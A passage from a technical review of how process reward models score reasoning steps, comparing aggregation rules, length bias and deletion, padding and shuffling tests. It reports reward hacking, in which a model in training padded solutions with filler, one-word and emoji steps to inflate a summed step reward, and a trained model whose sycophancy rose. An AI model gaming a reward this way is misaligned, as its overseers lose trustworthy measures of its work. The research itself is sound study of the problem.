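The product also has a length bias, towards fewer steps, but it did about as well as the mean. A made-up example suggests why. Suppose the PRM gives every sound step 0.99. One answer has ten sound steps, and another has eleven sound steps and a bad one that scores 0.1. The sum ranks the flawed answer higher, by 10.99 to 9.9, because with scores this high it is close to the number of steps. The product is 0.90 for the sound answer and 0.09 for the flawed one. A sound answer with twelve steps would get 0.89, so the product's bias matters only when two answers are nearly tied. The bias would be stronger with a PRM that gave sound steps lower scores.

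Beam search offers a further clue about the sum, because the chains in a beam all have the same number of steps until some finish, and until then a running total cannot favour longer ones. Cinquin and colleagues kept four partial chains after each step, ranking them by either their latest or their cumulative score. The cumulative score reached 71.9% and the latest score 71.8%. Neither beat best-of-8 with the last-step rule, although beam search generated about two and a half times as many tokens.

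### Why studies disagree about the best rule

Four rules nearly tied in that study, whereas disagreements were sharper in 2023 and 2024, when researchers worked with much weaker models. Early work with human labels favoured the minimum or the product. Later accounts differ on what Lightman and colleagues found in 2023. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, report that Lightman and colleagues found the minimum best. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, describe the minimum and the product as comparable, which fits better with Lightman and colleagues' use of the product.

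Snell and colleagues got the best results when they ranked answers by the score of the last step. They trained a PRM for Google's PaLM 2 on labels from 16 sampled continuations per step and tested it on competition mathematics. They suspected that the labels explained the difference from earlier work. The last score from a PRM of this kind already takes the whole solution into account.

Using only the last score turns the PRM into something like an outcome reward model, which scores the answer as a whole. Yet the PRM selected better answers than an outcome reward model trained from the same base model. Snell and colleagues suggest that step labels may be useful mainly for what the PRM learns from them in training.

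Sun and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training PRMs on both kinds of labels. They compared seven rules, including two unusual averages based on the odds that each step is correct. The last-step rule did poorly with PRMs trained on human labels and much better with PRMs trained on automatic ones. That makes sense if each human label applies only to its own step, because the last step can follow correctly from an earlier mistake. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the training solutions changed along with the labels. Both teams reported their comparisons as curves, so the size of the gaps is hard to state.

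The best rule also depended on how the program used the scores. Sun and colleagues found that the minimum worked well for best-of-N and the product for *weighted voting*, which adds up the scores of all answers with the same final result. In one example, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre, and the problem asks how far it gets in 90 seconds. The wrong result, 36 metres, had 139 votes, and the right one, 10 metres, had 99. Weighting the votes by product put the right result ahead, 23.7 to 11.3. One wrong solution's vote counted for only 0.000067.

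Length effects can also occur under the last-step rule. When Snell and colleagues searched harder for solutions that their PRM rated highly, some ended in repetitive steps with little information, and others shrank to one or two steps. The padding appeared at the end, the only place where an added step changes the last-step score if the other steps' scores don't change. Snell and colleagues give examples of these solutions but not a count, and the examples reflect errors in the PRM's scores as well as the effect of the rule.

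The ranking was very different for tool use. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 485 tasks that require a model to chain tools such as a search engine, a calculator and a Python interpreter. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters made 50 attempts at each task. The team repeatedly drew 30 of a task's 50 attempts at random and had a PRM pick the best.

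| Rule | Accuracy of the selected attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 60.25 |
| Mean | 25.74 |
| Minimum | 23.68 |
| Product | 23.06 |

The choice of rule mattered more here than the choice between process and outcome supervision. The PRM beat an outcome reward model by about 11 points with the maximum, but would have lost by more than 20 points with any of the other three rules.

After reading many of the attempts, Nath and colleagues concluded that the minimum and the mean penalise a wrong step too heavily when the model later recovers from it. An agent that calls the wrong tool can see the error and try another, whereas an early mistake in a calculation usually spoils everything after it. They also say the product favours short attempts, but they do not report how long the selected attempts were. The maximum tended to come from a late step, which they consider a better sign of success.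 If that is why it worked, the last-step rule might have done just as well, but they did not test it.

The maximum was by far the best rule for tool use but one of the two worst in Cinquin and colleagues' mathematics tests. So no rule is best for every task, and a ranking from mathematics may not hold for agents.

### Deleting one step from a pool of 32 answers

Accuracy misses some differences between rules, because two rules can pick different answers that are both right. Zheng instead measured how often a rule changes its pick when a copy of one answer with a step missing is added to the pool. A rule that favours chains with fewer steps should tend to pick such a copy.

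The problems come from two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, the latter a set of 500 competition problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, wrote 32 answers to each problem. The seven scorers were five PRMs and two InternLM2 reward models that Zheng adapted to score a chain step by step. Each combination of scorer and benchmark is a *cell*, which makes 14 cells. They contain 4,622 records but only 847 different problems, because several scorers rated the same ones.

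For each record, the test copies one answer and deletes a step from the copy. This is meant to leave a gap in the argument without changing the final answer. The scorer rates the shortened copy again, and the copy replaces another answer in the pool. The original stays in the pool, so the copy is selected only if it ranks above both the original and the other answers. The product and the geometric mean rank the same pool using the same scores.

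The table shows how often each rule changed its pick, in per cent.

| Scorer | GSM8K, product | GSM8K, geometric mean | MATH-500, product | MATH-500, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 4.0 | 3.2 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| RLHFlow-8B | 4.4 | 2.8 | 12.6 | 5.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | 10.2 | 3.9 | 19.4 | 11.1 |
| Skywork-7B | 24.1 | 9.6 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| Skywork-1.5B | 22.0 | 11.6 | 21.0 | 8.9 |
| InternLM2-7B | 15.6 | 6.5 | 20.2 | 9.8 |
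| InternLM2-1.8B | 32.6 | 5.8 | 31.2 | 13.3 |

Ranking by the product changed the selected answer more often in all 14 cells. The gap averaged 9.6 percentage points (95% interval 8.5 to 10.9) and was statistically significant in 11 cells after a correction for multiple tests. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the sample of problems, but not for variation across scorers or ways of deleting steps.

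In a few records the copy replaced the answer that one of the two rules had picked, so that rule's pick had to change whatever the scores were. When Zheng excluded those records, 4,459 remained and the gap was 9.9 points. Every changed pick in these remaining records went to the shortened copy. Among records where both rules had originally picked a right answer, the gap ranged from about 7 to about 11 points across the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, and it did not grow steadily with difficulty.

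The results for Qwen's PRM were much weaker. In the cleaner set, the product changed 12 of 397 picks on GSM8K and the geometric mean changed 7. Five problems changed only under the product and none only under the geometric mean. If the two rules were equally steady, a split this uneven would still occur one time in 16 (p = 0.0625). On MATH-500, the counts were 17 and 11 out of 302 (p = 0.0703). With all the records included, the p-values rose to 0.549 and 0.503. A small trial of the 72-billion-parameter version on 143 GSM8K problems was also inconclusive, with 13 changes under the product and 8 under the geometric mean (p = 0.125).

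The gap may be small because Qwen's PRM scores sound steps close to 1, so deleting one barely raises an answer's score. A PRM that penalized the missing step more severely could produce the same result.

The geometric mean was not the steadiest rule. On the full set of records, the selected answer changed 10.1 percentage points less often under the minimum than under the product, and 12.7 points less often under the last step than under the product.

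### Whether scorers notice a missing step

Deleting a step automatically raises the product of the step scores, and only rescoring can cancel that gain. To test whether scorers detect a missing step, Zheng compared deleting necessary steps with deleting inert ones, such as restatements. Each benchmark supplied 200 pairs, matched on difficulty and on the deleted step's position and length in tokens.

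In all 14 cells, deleting a necessary step raised the product less often than deleting an inert one. The difference ranged from 9 percentage points for InternLM2-1.8B on MATH-500 to 41 for Math-Shepherd on GSM8K. For Qwen's PRM it was 33.5 points on GSM8K and 14.5 on MATH-500. The scores therefore seem to reflect missing steps to some degree, but often not enough to keep the shortened copy from scoring higher.

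Deleting a low-scoring step brings a larger automatic gain, so the scores of the deleted steps could have produced this pattern on their own. Zheng matched the deletions again on that gain. The difference kept its sign in every cell, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 13 of them. But the two deletions in a pair nearly always came from different problems, so other differences between the problems may explain part of the result.

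### When a changed pick is a worse one

A changed pick is not necessarily a mistake. If the missing step was a restatement that a labeller wrongly marked as necessary, the shorter answer is just as good. If the step did matter, the argument is worse but the final answer is the same, so accuracy doesn't fall. A rule that keeps its pick is not necessarily good either. For example, a rule that always took the first answer in the pool would never change its pick in this test, because the copy goes last or second to last.

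Zheng also compared accuracy on the unedited pools, using Qwen's PRM. The product and the geometric mean each picked a correct answer for 447 of the 500 GSM8K problems. On MATH-500, the product picked a correct answer for 372 problems and the geometric mean for 369. The two rules picked different answers from the pool on 121 GSM8K problems and 216 MATH-500 problems, but both picks were correct on 107 of those GSM8K problems and 149 of those MATH-500 problems.

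Removing the step count from the product by taking the geometric mean therefore did not detectably improve accuracy, whereas removing it from the sum raised accuracy by 4.5 points in Cinquin and colleagues' tests. Switching from the product to the geometric mean could still lower accuracy, since the 95% interval on MATH-500 runs from a 0.8-point advantage for the geometric mean to a 2-point advantage for the product.

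Human judgments give some evidence that the changed picks can be worse. Readers compared 200 pairs of correct answers on which the two rules had disagreed after a deletion. Most readers preferred the geometric mean's pick in 113 pairs, had no preference in 84, and preferred the product's pick in one. The other two pairs had no majority. All the pairs came from the deletion test with InternLM2 and Skywork scorers. The two answers in each pair also differed in length by design, so some readers may have just liked the fuller one.

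On unedited pools of answers, readers saw little difference between the picks. In 374 of 420 pairs, a majority had no preference. The product's pick won 15 pairs and the other rule's pick won 28, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.066). For Qwen's PRM, 137 of 140 pairs ended in no preference. The harm shown by the deletion test may therefore be uncommon among answers that a model writes on its own.

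The geometric mean is steadier than the product because, if the remaining steps keep their scores, it rises only when the deleted step scored below average. Deleting a step that the argument needs can therefore still raise it, if that step scored low. In the deletion test, the answer it selected changed in 3% to 13% of records, depending on the cell. This is a reason to prefer it to the product when complete reasoning matters, but the minimum and the last step were even steadier.

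### Claims withdrawn from the benchmark

The revised paper on the benchmark withdraws several earlier claims. One was that three independent experts had confirmed the human judgements. An audit found that their three completed workbooks were byte-for-byte identical, so there is evidence of at most one expert. Zheng also withdrew a significant result for the 72-billion-parameter PRM on 600 problems, because the records cover only the 143 GSM8K problems. The paper no longer claims results for pools of eight answers or a replication on a DeepSeek model, because the supporting records were missing.

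The shortened copy replaced an answer chosen by its place in the list. Earlier text wrongly said that it replaced the lowest-scoring answer in the pool. The surviving records don't show whether the edited answers were correct, so they can't confirm an earlier summary's claim that no deletion had ever turned a right pick into a wrong one.

The main comparison is a recount of stored picks, and Zheng did not run the scorers again. The step scores of the shortened copies in that test are also missing, so anyone who wants to try a new rule on the same test would first have to rescore the copies.

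## Editing experiments: longer wording, repeated steps and shuffled steps

Long answers differ from short ones in more than length, so a ranking of finished answers cannot show whether a scorer favours length itself. Researchers can test this more directly by changing one feature of a chain, such as the wordiness of its steps, and rescoring it. The deletion test in *StrictPRMBench* worked this way. Other teams have lengthened steps without changing their number, added redundant steps, cut chains in half or shuffled their steps.

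### Longer steps with the same meaning

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested their survey's idea that PRMs prefer wordier steps. They took solutions to problems in MATH-500 and GSM-Plus, a set of varied grade-school problems, and lengthened the steps in two ways. In the first, they repeated a step's text within that step. In the second, they had a DeepSeek model rewrite each step in more words and told it to keep the number of steps and leave any mistakes in place. For example, "Figure out r" became "Determine the value of r". The team checked 300 rewritten sentences by hand, and 95.3% passed.

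A PRM then scored both versions, and the longer steps (those with more tokens) consistently got higher scores. Zheng and colleagues plot the two distributions but give no average, so the size of the rise is hard to state.

### A causal diagram and three corrections

The team drew a causal diagram with five variables to separate the length bias from legitimate effects. The text of a step ($S$) determines its length ($L$) and whether it is correct ($C$). The PRM's score ($P$) should depend only on $C$, and the bias is a second arrow from $L$ to $P$. Other features, such as fluency, also affect the score, but the team considers their effect minor.

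Leaving those other features aside, the corrected score should be

$$P(C, L) - P(C^*, L)$$

The first term is the PRM's actual score. The second is the score it would give a step of the same length if correctness played no part. Nobody can observe the second term, so Zheng and colleagues approximate the difference with

$$r^* = r\,\sigma(b) - c\,\sigma(b) - \alpha \ell$$

Here $r$ is the PRM's score, $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the step, and $b$ is the output of a second model, which the function $\sigma$ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. The constants $c$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the correction. The method has three parts:

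- The *length penalty* $\alpha\ell$ subtracts a fixed amount for every token in the step.
- The *bias estimator*, which produces $b$, is a language model with half a billion parameters. It is meant to pick up wordiness that a token count misses. To keep it from judging the content, the team randomly shifts each token's number in the vocabulary by up to five places, which garbles the words but keeps the length. Without this noise, accuracy fell and the selected solutions got longer.
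- *Joint training* updates the PRM and the estimator together. Besides the usual loss for wrong labels, it adds $\lambda_r \rho_r^2 - \lambda_b \rho_b^2$, where $\rho_r$ is the correlation between the PRM's score and tokens per step, and $\rho_b$ is the same correlation for the estimator. Training pushes the PRM's correlation towards zero and the estimator's away from zero.

A larger bias estimate can raise a step's corrected score, which is not what the formula's description suggests. Collecting terms gives $r^* = \sigma(b)(r - c) - \alpha\ell$, so this happens for any step that scores above $c$. With $r = 0.9$ and $c = 0.5$, increasing $\sigma(b)$ from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the first term from 0.24 to 0.32. For such steps, the estimator counteracts a preference for long steps only if its output falls as length rises, but the squared correlation in the training loss allows the output to rise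 or fall with length.

Joint training also treats any correlation between score and length as bias. But some of that correlation may reflect real differences in quality, since Zheng and colleagues note that extremely short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning.

### What the corrections achieved

The selection test used 16 solutions per problem, eight originals and eight lengthened versions. The program picked the solution whose lowest step score was highest. The table shows results for solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct and the average length of the selected solutions, apparently in tokens.

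| Correction | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | MATH-500 length | GSM-Plus accuracy (%) | GSM-Plus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 555.7 | 71.0 | 324.6 |
| Penalty only | 44.8 | 495.1 | 71.5 | 300.1 |
| Estimator only | 44.8 | 525.0 | 71.5 | 303.6 |
| Estimator and penalty | 48.0 | 370.4 | 72.1 | 258.6 |
| Joint training and estimator | 48.2 | 494.9 | 73.2 | 237.4 |
| All three | 49.2 | 313.2 | 73.8 | 202.5 |

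The paper gives two MATH-500 accuracies for the penalty alone, 44.8% and 43.2%, and the average it reports is consistent with the higher one. Either way, the penalty alone shortened the selected solutions without making them more accurate on MATH-500. All three corrections together raised accuracy by 4.4 points on MATH-500 and 2.8 points on GSM-Plus. With solutions from two weaker models, the gains were between 0.2 and 1.9 points.

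The drop in length is weaker evidence than the gains in accuracy. Half the pool consists of padded versions that should have the same final answers as the originals, so a scorer can shorten its picks just by choosing originals over their padded copies. A length penalty would cause that even if the PRM had no bias. Accuracy improves only if the scorer chooses better between solutions with different answers.

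The estimator and the penalty can also correct an existing PRM without retraining it. On the Llama solutions to MATH-500, they raised the accuracy of Qwen's PRM from 45.0% to 49.0%. But with EurusPRM, another open PRM, accuracy on solutions from MetaMath-Mistral-7B fell from 43.2% to 42.0%.

The uncorrected PRM also sometimes picked worse answers from a larger pool of candidates, much as a wider beam search made translations worse.

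Zheng and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using a PRM with and without the correction. Training with the corrected PRM led to higher accuracy on MATH-500 and shorter outputs, but the paper shows these gains only in a chart. Outside mathematics, they applied the correction to the PRM from *VersaPRM* and reported better accuracy and shorter responses in fields including economics, biology and philosophy.

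### Why the number of steps remains uncorrected

This method corrects only for the number of tokens per step. The experiment behind it held the number of steps fixed, so it cannot show how a PRM responds to extra steps. The penalty can even increase the benefit of splitting steps.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.001 and the lowest-scoring step in a chain has 100 tokens and a score of 0.81. The penalty reduces that score to 0.71. If the model splits the step into two lines of 50 tokens and the PRM still gives each line 0.81, each ends up at 0.76. The chain's minimum score rises, although the wording and the PRM's scores have not changed.

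The penalty barely affects short filler lines. A ten-token restatement that scores 0.95 loses only 0.01, so it still adds 0.94 to a sum, and it leaves the minimum unchanged in the example above. For that line to lower the sum, $\alpha$ would have to exceed 0.095, and a useful step of 100 tokens would then lose more than 9.5 points.

When step scores are averaged, the length penalty can replace a bias towards long steps with an incentive to write many short ones. For example, a chain might have three 100-token steps that each score 0.9. Adding a ten-token filler line that scores 0.85 would lower the mean without the penalty. The penalty reduces the original steps to 0.80 and the filler to 0.84, so adding the same line raises the mean.

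### Scorers with little bias or the opposite bias

Other scorers do not give longer steps higher scores. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rephrase solutions or make them more or less wordy, then scored the results with two open PRMs, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The score changed by less than 0.1 for the vast majority of samples. They take this as a sign that these PRMs have largely overcome the length bias of older reward models.

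That result is compatible with the bias reported in *CoLD*. Tiwari and colleagues compared only one score per chain (the last step's score for Skywork and the lowest step score for Qwen), so their comparison would miss a rise in the other steps' scores. A shift of less than 0.1 can also be enough for a padded copy to be selected when several candidates score close to 1, as sound solutions often do with Qwen's PRM.

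General language models can err in the other direction when they act as judges. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to mark 594,690 steps from PRM800K as sound or unsound, and compared its marks with the human labels. GPT-5-mini passed 83.1% of the steps, while the human labellers passed 91.3%. For steps of more than 200 characters, GPT-5-mini's pass rate was about 30 percentage points below the human rate. The comparison counted steps labelled neutral as unsound, so human leniency toward filler doesn't explain the gap.

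This comparison used existing steps, not edited ones, and long steps tend to come late in a chain. GPT-5-mini was 2.7 points too lenient in the first fifth of a chain and 32.2 points too strict in the last fifth. It was strictest with late restatements, where it was 43.9 points too strict. Murugaboopathy and colleagues suggest that uncertainty builds up as the chain gets longer, that the model confuses a step's soundness with its closeness to the final answer, and that late steps are longer and more complex. Only editing the same steps to make them longer could separate these causes.

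The team then told GPT-5-mini about its bias and asked it to grade again. On 1,000 steps, the gap shrank from 7.8 points to 0.9. On a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, however, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. The feedback made GPT-5-mini less strict but hardly better at telling sound steps from unsound ones.

A correction for length bias therefore has to be chosen for the specific scorer. A length penalty that helps a PRM that overrates wordy steps would make GPT-5-mini's scores worse, because GPT-5-mini already scores long steps too low.

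Length bias was found earlier in reward models that score whole answers. Tiwari and colleagues trace the finding to work from 2023, in which longer answers received inflated scores regardless of quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still found clear rank correlations between length and score, and in one case an attempted correction raised the correlation from 0.369 to 0.441.

### Whether redundant steps pass

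Padding a solution with extra steps raises its score only if the scorer fails to flag them. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly with a benchmark of correct PRM800K solutions that GPT-4o rewrote to contain a particular kind of flaw. In 758 of the 6,216 problems, the flaw is redundancy, meaning steps that could be removed without affecting the correctness of the solution. Those chains have 15.3 steps on average, of which two are redundant.

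The benchmark's score combines two F1 scores, one for recognising good steps and one for recognising flawed steps. F1 measures accuracy, counting both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing scores 50 on the whole benchmark.

| Scorer | Redundancy | All kinds of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 80.2 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking, prompted as a judge | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 57.0 | 66.8 |
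| ReasonEval-7B | 61.0 | 60.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 56.4 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 50.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 49.0 | 65.5 |
| Math-Shepherd | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Average of 14 open PRMs | 50.5 | 57.7 |

The open PRMs did about as well on redundancy as random guessing. Qwen's largest PRM was the best of them overall but scored only 50.4 on redundancy. The prompted models did better but still scored well below humans. They date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may have narrowed the gap.

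A PRM with a low redundancy score offers little protection against padding on its own. It may still predict its training labels well, since some labelling schemes count filler as correct.

Some PRMs also accept too many flawed steps. Across all kinds of flaw, Song and colleagues found that ReasonEval-7B recognised 95.5% of the good steps but only 21.2% of the flawed ones, while RLHFlow's PRM recognised 95.0% and 13.0%. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) identifies the training data as one cause. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are, because a single incorrect step makes the whole solution incorrect. A PRM trained mostly on correct steps tends to predict "correct" too often.

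Newer labels help somewhat. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, label a step by how far it shifts a language model's belief towards the right answer and away from wrong ones:

$$r_i = \log \frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $s_i$ is the step, $A$ is the right answer and $\tilde{A}_1, \ldots, \tilde{A}_M$ are plausible wrong answers. A step that gives the model no new information leaves every probability about the same, so its raw label is close to zero.

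The team trained PRMs with 4 billion parameters on four kinds of labels and tested them on the same benchmark. With labels from sampled continuations, the redundancy score was 37.6. Adding a term for progress, as Setlur and colleagues do, raised it to 45.7. The new labels reached 50.2, and a mixture of new labels and sampled continuations reached 51.3. The ranking fits the idea that labels based on a step's contribution make a PRM less likely to score filler highly. But the best of these PRMs only matched the average open PRM from the year before.

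### Missing steps and mismatched questions

Shuffling the steps tests whether a scorer is sensitive to how one step depends on another. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does not test this, because none of its edits reorder the steps. Its "question shuffling" condition pairs a solution with the question from a different problem and leaves the steps in order. The other edits remove the question, replace the numbers in it, or delete the first half, the second half or all of the steps.

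The table shows how well three PRMs selected answers after some of these edits, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. The two Skywork PRMs chose among 16 answers from a Qwen model, and RLHFlow's PRM chose among eight from a much weaker Llama model.

| Text given to the PRM | Skywork-1.5B (%) | Skywork-7B (%) | RLHFlow-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full question and solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 33.0 |
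| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 30.8 |
| Second half of the steps removed | 64.6 | 64.5 | 29.7 |
| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 64.7 | 23.2 |
| No PRM, one answer only | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 |

Removing the question barely affected the Skywork PRMs' performance. Substituting a wrong question was more harmful, and RLHFlow's PRM then selected worse answers than the Llama model gave on a single attempt. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess a text's internal consistency more than whether the solution follows from the problem. However, PRMs differ in their sensitivity to the question. When Tiwari and colleagues swapped questions, Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's hardly changed.

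Deleting the first half of each chain gives the most useful result for length, because Xu and colleagues scored each chain by its last step. The edit doesn't change that step's text, so any change in the score must come from rescoring the step without the first half. The PRMs kept between half and three-quarters of their advantage over a single answer, so much of what they use to pick an answer evidently lies in the later steps. Such a PRM may miss a gap near the start of an argument, which would help explain why shortened copies often won in *StrictPRMBench*.

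Differences of one percentage point or less in the table may be noise. For example, with the second half of the steps missing, the smaller Skywork PRM scored 65.0% with four candidates, 64.2% with eight and 64.6% with 16.

### Shuffled steps

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) shuffled whole steps in *CRoS*, which aims to reward a model for reasoning that its answer depends on. They used no PRM. They treated each non-empty line as a step and drew two random orders of the lines, keeping only orders that differed enough from the original. They left out chains with fewer than four steps.

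A frozen copy of the model, saved before training, then reads the problem with the original or a shuffled chain and computes how likely the original final answer is. The score is the average drop:

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde{s}^{(j)})$$

Here $s$ is the original chain, $\tilde{s}^{(1)}, \ldots, \tilde{s}^{(M)}$ are the shuffled versions, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of the final answer. The formula normalises for the number of tokens in the answer, but not for the number of steps in the chain.

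During training with GRPO, the program ranks the correct answers in each group by $F$ and adds a bonus that runs from negative for the lowest rank to positive for the highest. Wrong answers get no bonus or penalty from this term. The bonus is therefore highest for a correct answer that becomes less likely when its steps are out of order. A list of interchangeable remarks would get a low bonus, because shuffling doesn't make it less likely.

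Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on two kinds of logic and number puzzles. After training with the bonus, it solved 46.8% of problems from five unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, compared with 41.8% after training with an outcome reward alone and 43.8% with the best rival method. The lead over that rival was 15 of 500 problems. On new puzzles of the two familiar kinds, at the standard difficulty, the model solved 34.5% with or without the bonus.

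Two rival methods delete steps instead of shuffling them and reward the model when the deletion changes the answer or makes it less likely. Models trained this way wrote chains averaging only 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under the outcome reward and 1,762 under the shuffling reward. Fewer of their steps were informative, and under a third of their chains explicitly derived the final answer. Yu and colleagues think these models learned to leave out useful information, which made their answers closer to guesses that any deletion could easily change.

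The shuffling reward avoided this collapse in token count, but token counts don't show how the number of steps changed. Because a line break defines a step, a model might make its chain more fragile by breaking sentences across lines, which would raise $F$ without improving the reasoning.

The trained model also acknowledged more often that a hint had influenced its answer, in 34.0% of cases compared with 20.2% for the original model. But its sycophancy score, which measures how readily it goes along with a hint, rose from 0.106 to 0.218. The model also declined fewer unanswerable questions. On one set of them, its refusal rate fell from 11.3% to 4.0%, compared with 7.6% after training with the outcome reward. Yu and colleagues suspect that a model that relies more on its written reasoning is also more likely to follow that reasoning to an answer when it should give none.

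No published study appears to have tested how shuffling steps affects a length-normalised score, such as the mean or geometric mean of a PRM's step scores. Since these means don't depend on order, shuffling can change them only if the PRM scores the steps differently in their new order. Xu and colleagues showed that missing early steps can change a later step's score, but they did not show that reordering the same steps can. A good test would shuffle both chains whose steps build on each other and chains whose steps are interchangeable. The score should fall for the first kind and stay the same for the second.

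## Training runs in which step rewards add up

A model in training adapts to its step scores, so a slight preference for more steps can grow over hundreds of updates. Three research teams have traced such effects in training with step rewards. Whether the chains grew or shrank depended mostly on whether an extra step raised or lowered the total reward.

### Repeated steps under a summed PRM score

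Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, gave an early report of step inflation. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. The model earned a success reward for a right final answer, plus the PRM's score $p_t$ for each of its $T$ steps:

$$R = \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t + \text{success}$$

A penalty for drifting too far from the original model was subtracted from this total. In the team's main runs, a right answer added 5 to the reward and each step added at most 1. Six unnecessary steps scored at 0.9 each would therefore add 5.4, more than a right answer.

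Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the problems in the MATH test set. Training on the success reward alone raised this to 30.6%. With the PRM scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and the number of steps and tokens rose sharply.

One solution to a problem asking for the tenth term of a sequence shows what the model had learned. It began with "Understand pattern." and "Find known numbers.", which the PRM scored at 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Even these nonsense steps raised the return, because their scores were positive. No step can score above 1, so the total return of 146.42 required more than 140 steps.

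The PRM's training labels probably contributed. Gao and colleagues sampled eight continuations from each step and labelled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing passes this test as long as the problem is still solvable.

The team also padded finished solutions by hand, either adding lines such as "Step done." to the end or repeating a step from the middle. Summing the PRM scores gave both kinds of padded solution far higher returns than the originals, even with a penalty for each step. Rescaling the PRM scores by their mean and standard deviation only delayed the drop in accuracy, which was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five.

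### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs that put a ceiling on the return. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and then sets anything positive to zero:

$$r_t = \min(p_t - \eta,\ 0)$$

*Delta* subtracts the next step's score from the current one and pays nothing for the last step, where the success reward takes over:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} p_t - p_{t+1} & \text{if } t < T-1 \\ p_t & \text{if } t = T-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } t = T \end{cases}$$

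The table applies both to an invented four-step solution, with $\eta = 0.85$ and without the success reward.

| Step | PRM score | Clip reward | Delta reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.37 | −0.25 | 0.95 |

Adding two restatements, each scored at 0.95, before the last step would raise the plain sum to 5.27. The Clip total would stay at −0.25, because sound steps get a reward of zero. The Delta total would stay at 0.95, because the differences telescope to the score of the first step. A nonsense line scored at 0.13 would still raise the plain sum, but it would lower the Clip total by 0.72.

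Delta looks like the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues, but it subtracts in the opposite order. With progress rewards, the credit for a step depends on where the chain ends up. Under Delta, the rewards from any step onward add up to that step's own score plus the success reward.

The model can still have a reason to pad despite the ceiling on Delta's total, because training credits a token only with the rewards from its own step onward. Suppose the model has finished step 3 and can either write the last line or restate something first. The last line earns the success reward alone, while the restatement earns the success reward plus 0.95. The offsetting deduction applies to step 3, which the model has already written. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive, since a sound restatement then adds nothing to the success reward.

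The table gives accuracy on MATH after training with each reward. The first column is for answers in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and the second is for answers in which it samples each token from its predicted probabilities.

| Reward | Most probable tokens (%) | Sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Success only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Success + PRM score | 11.2 | 14.7 |
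| Success + Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Success + Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Success + Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Both repairs stopped the collapse but added little else, since the success reward alone accounts for most of the improvement. Gao and colleagues then used the combined version on six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Compared with the success reward alone, it changed accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 points when the models always chose the most probable token, and raised it by 0.4 to 1.8 points when they sampled. They do not report step counts for the repaired runs, so some padding may have remained without hurting accuracy.

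### Why thinking gained and solving lost

The main argument of *Stop Summation* is that the sum itself causes the trouble. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t} p_i$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If every step scores 0.9 and there is no discounting, the first step's return is 2.7 in a chain of three steps and 27 in a chain of thirty. The range of possible returns grows with the number of steps, which makes training less stable and gives the model a reason to write more of whatever scores well.

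A chain of nine steps from an actual training run shows a subtler problem. The first three "thinking" steps planned the approach, and the other six carried out the solution, with several errors. The PRM in this project could give negative scores. The last column shows the credit under a softened form of the method the team proposed instead.

| Step | Kind | PRM score | Summed return | Proposed return |
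|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
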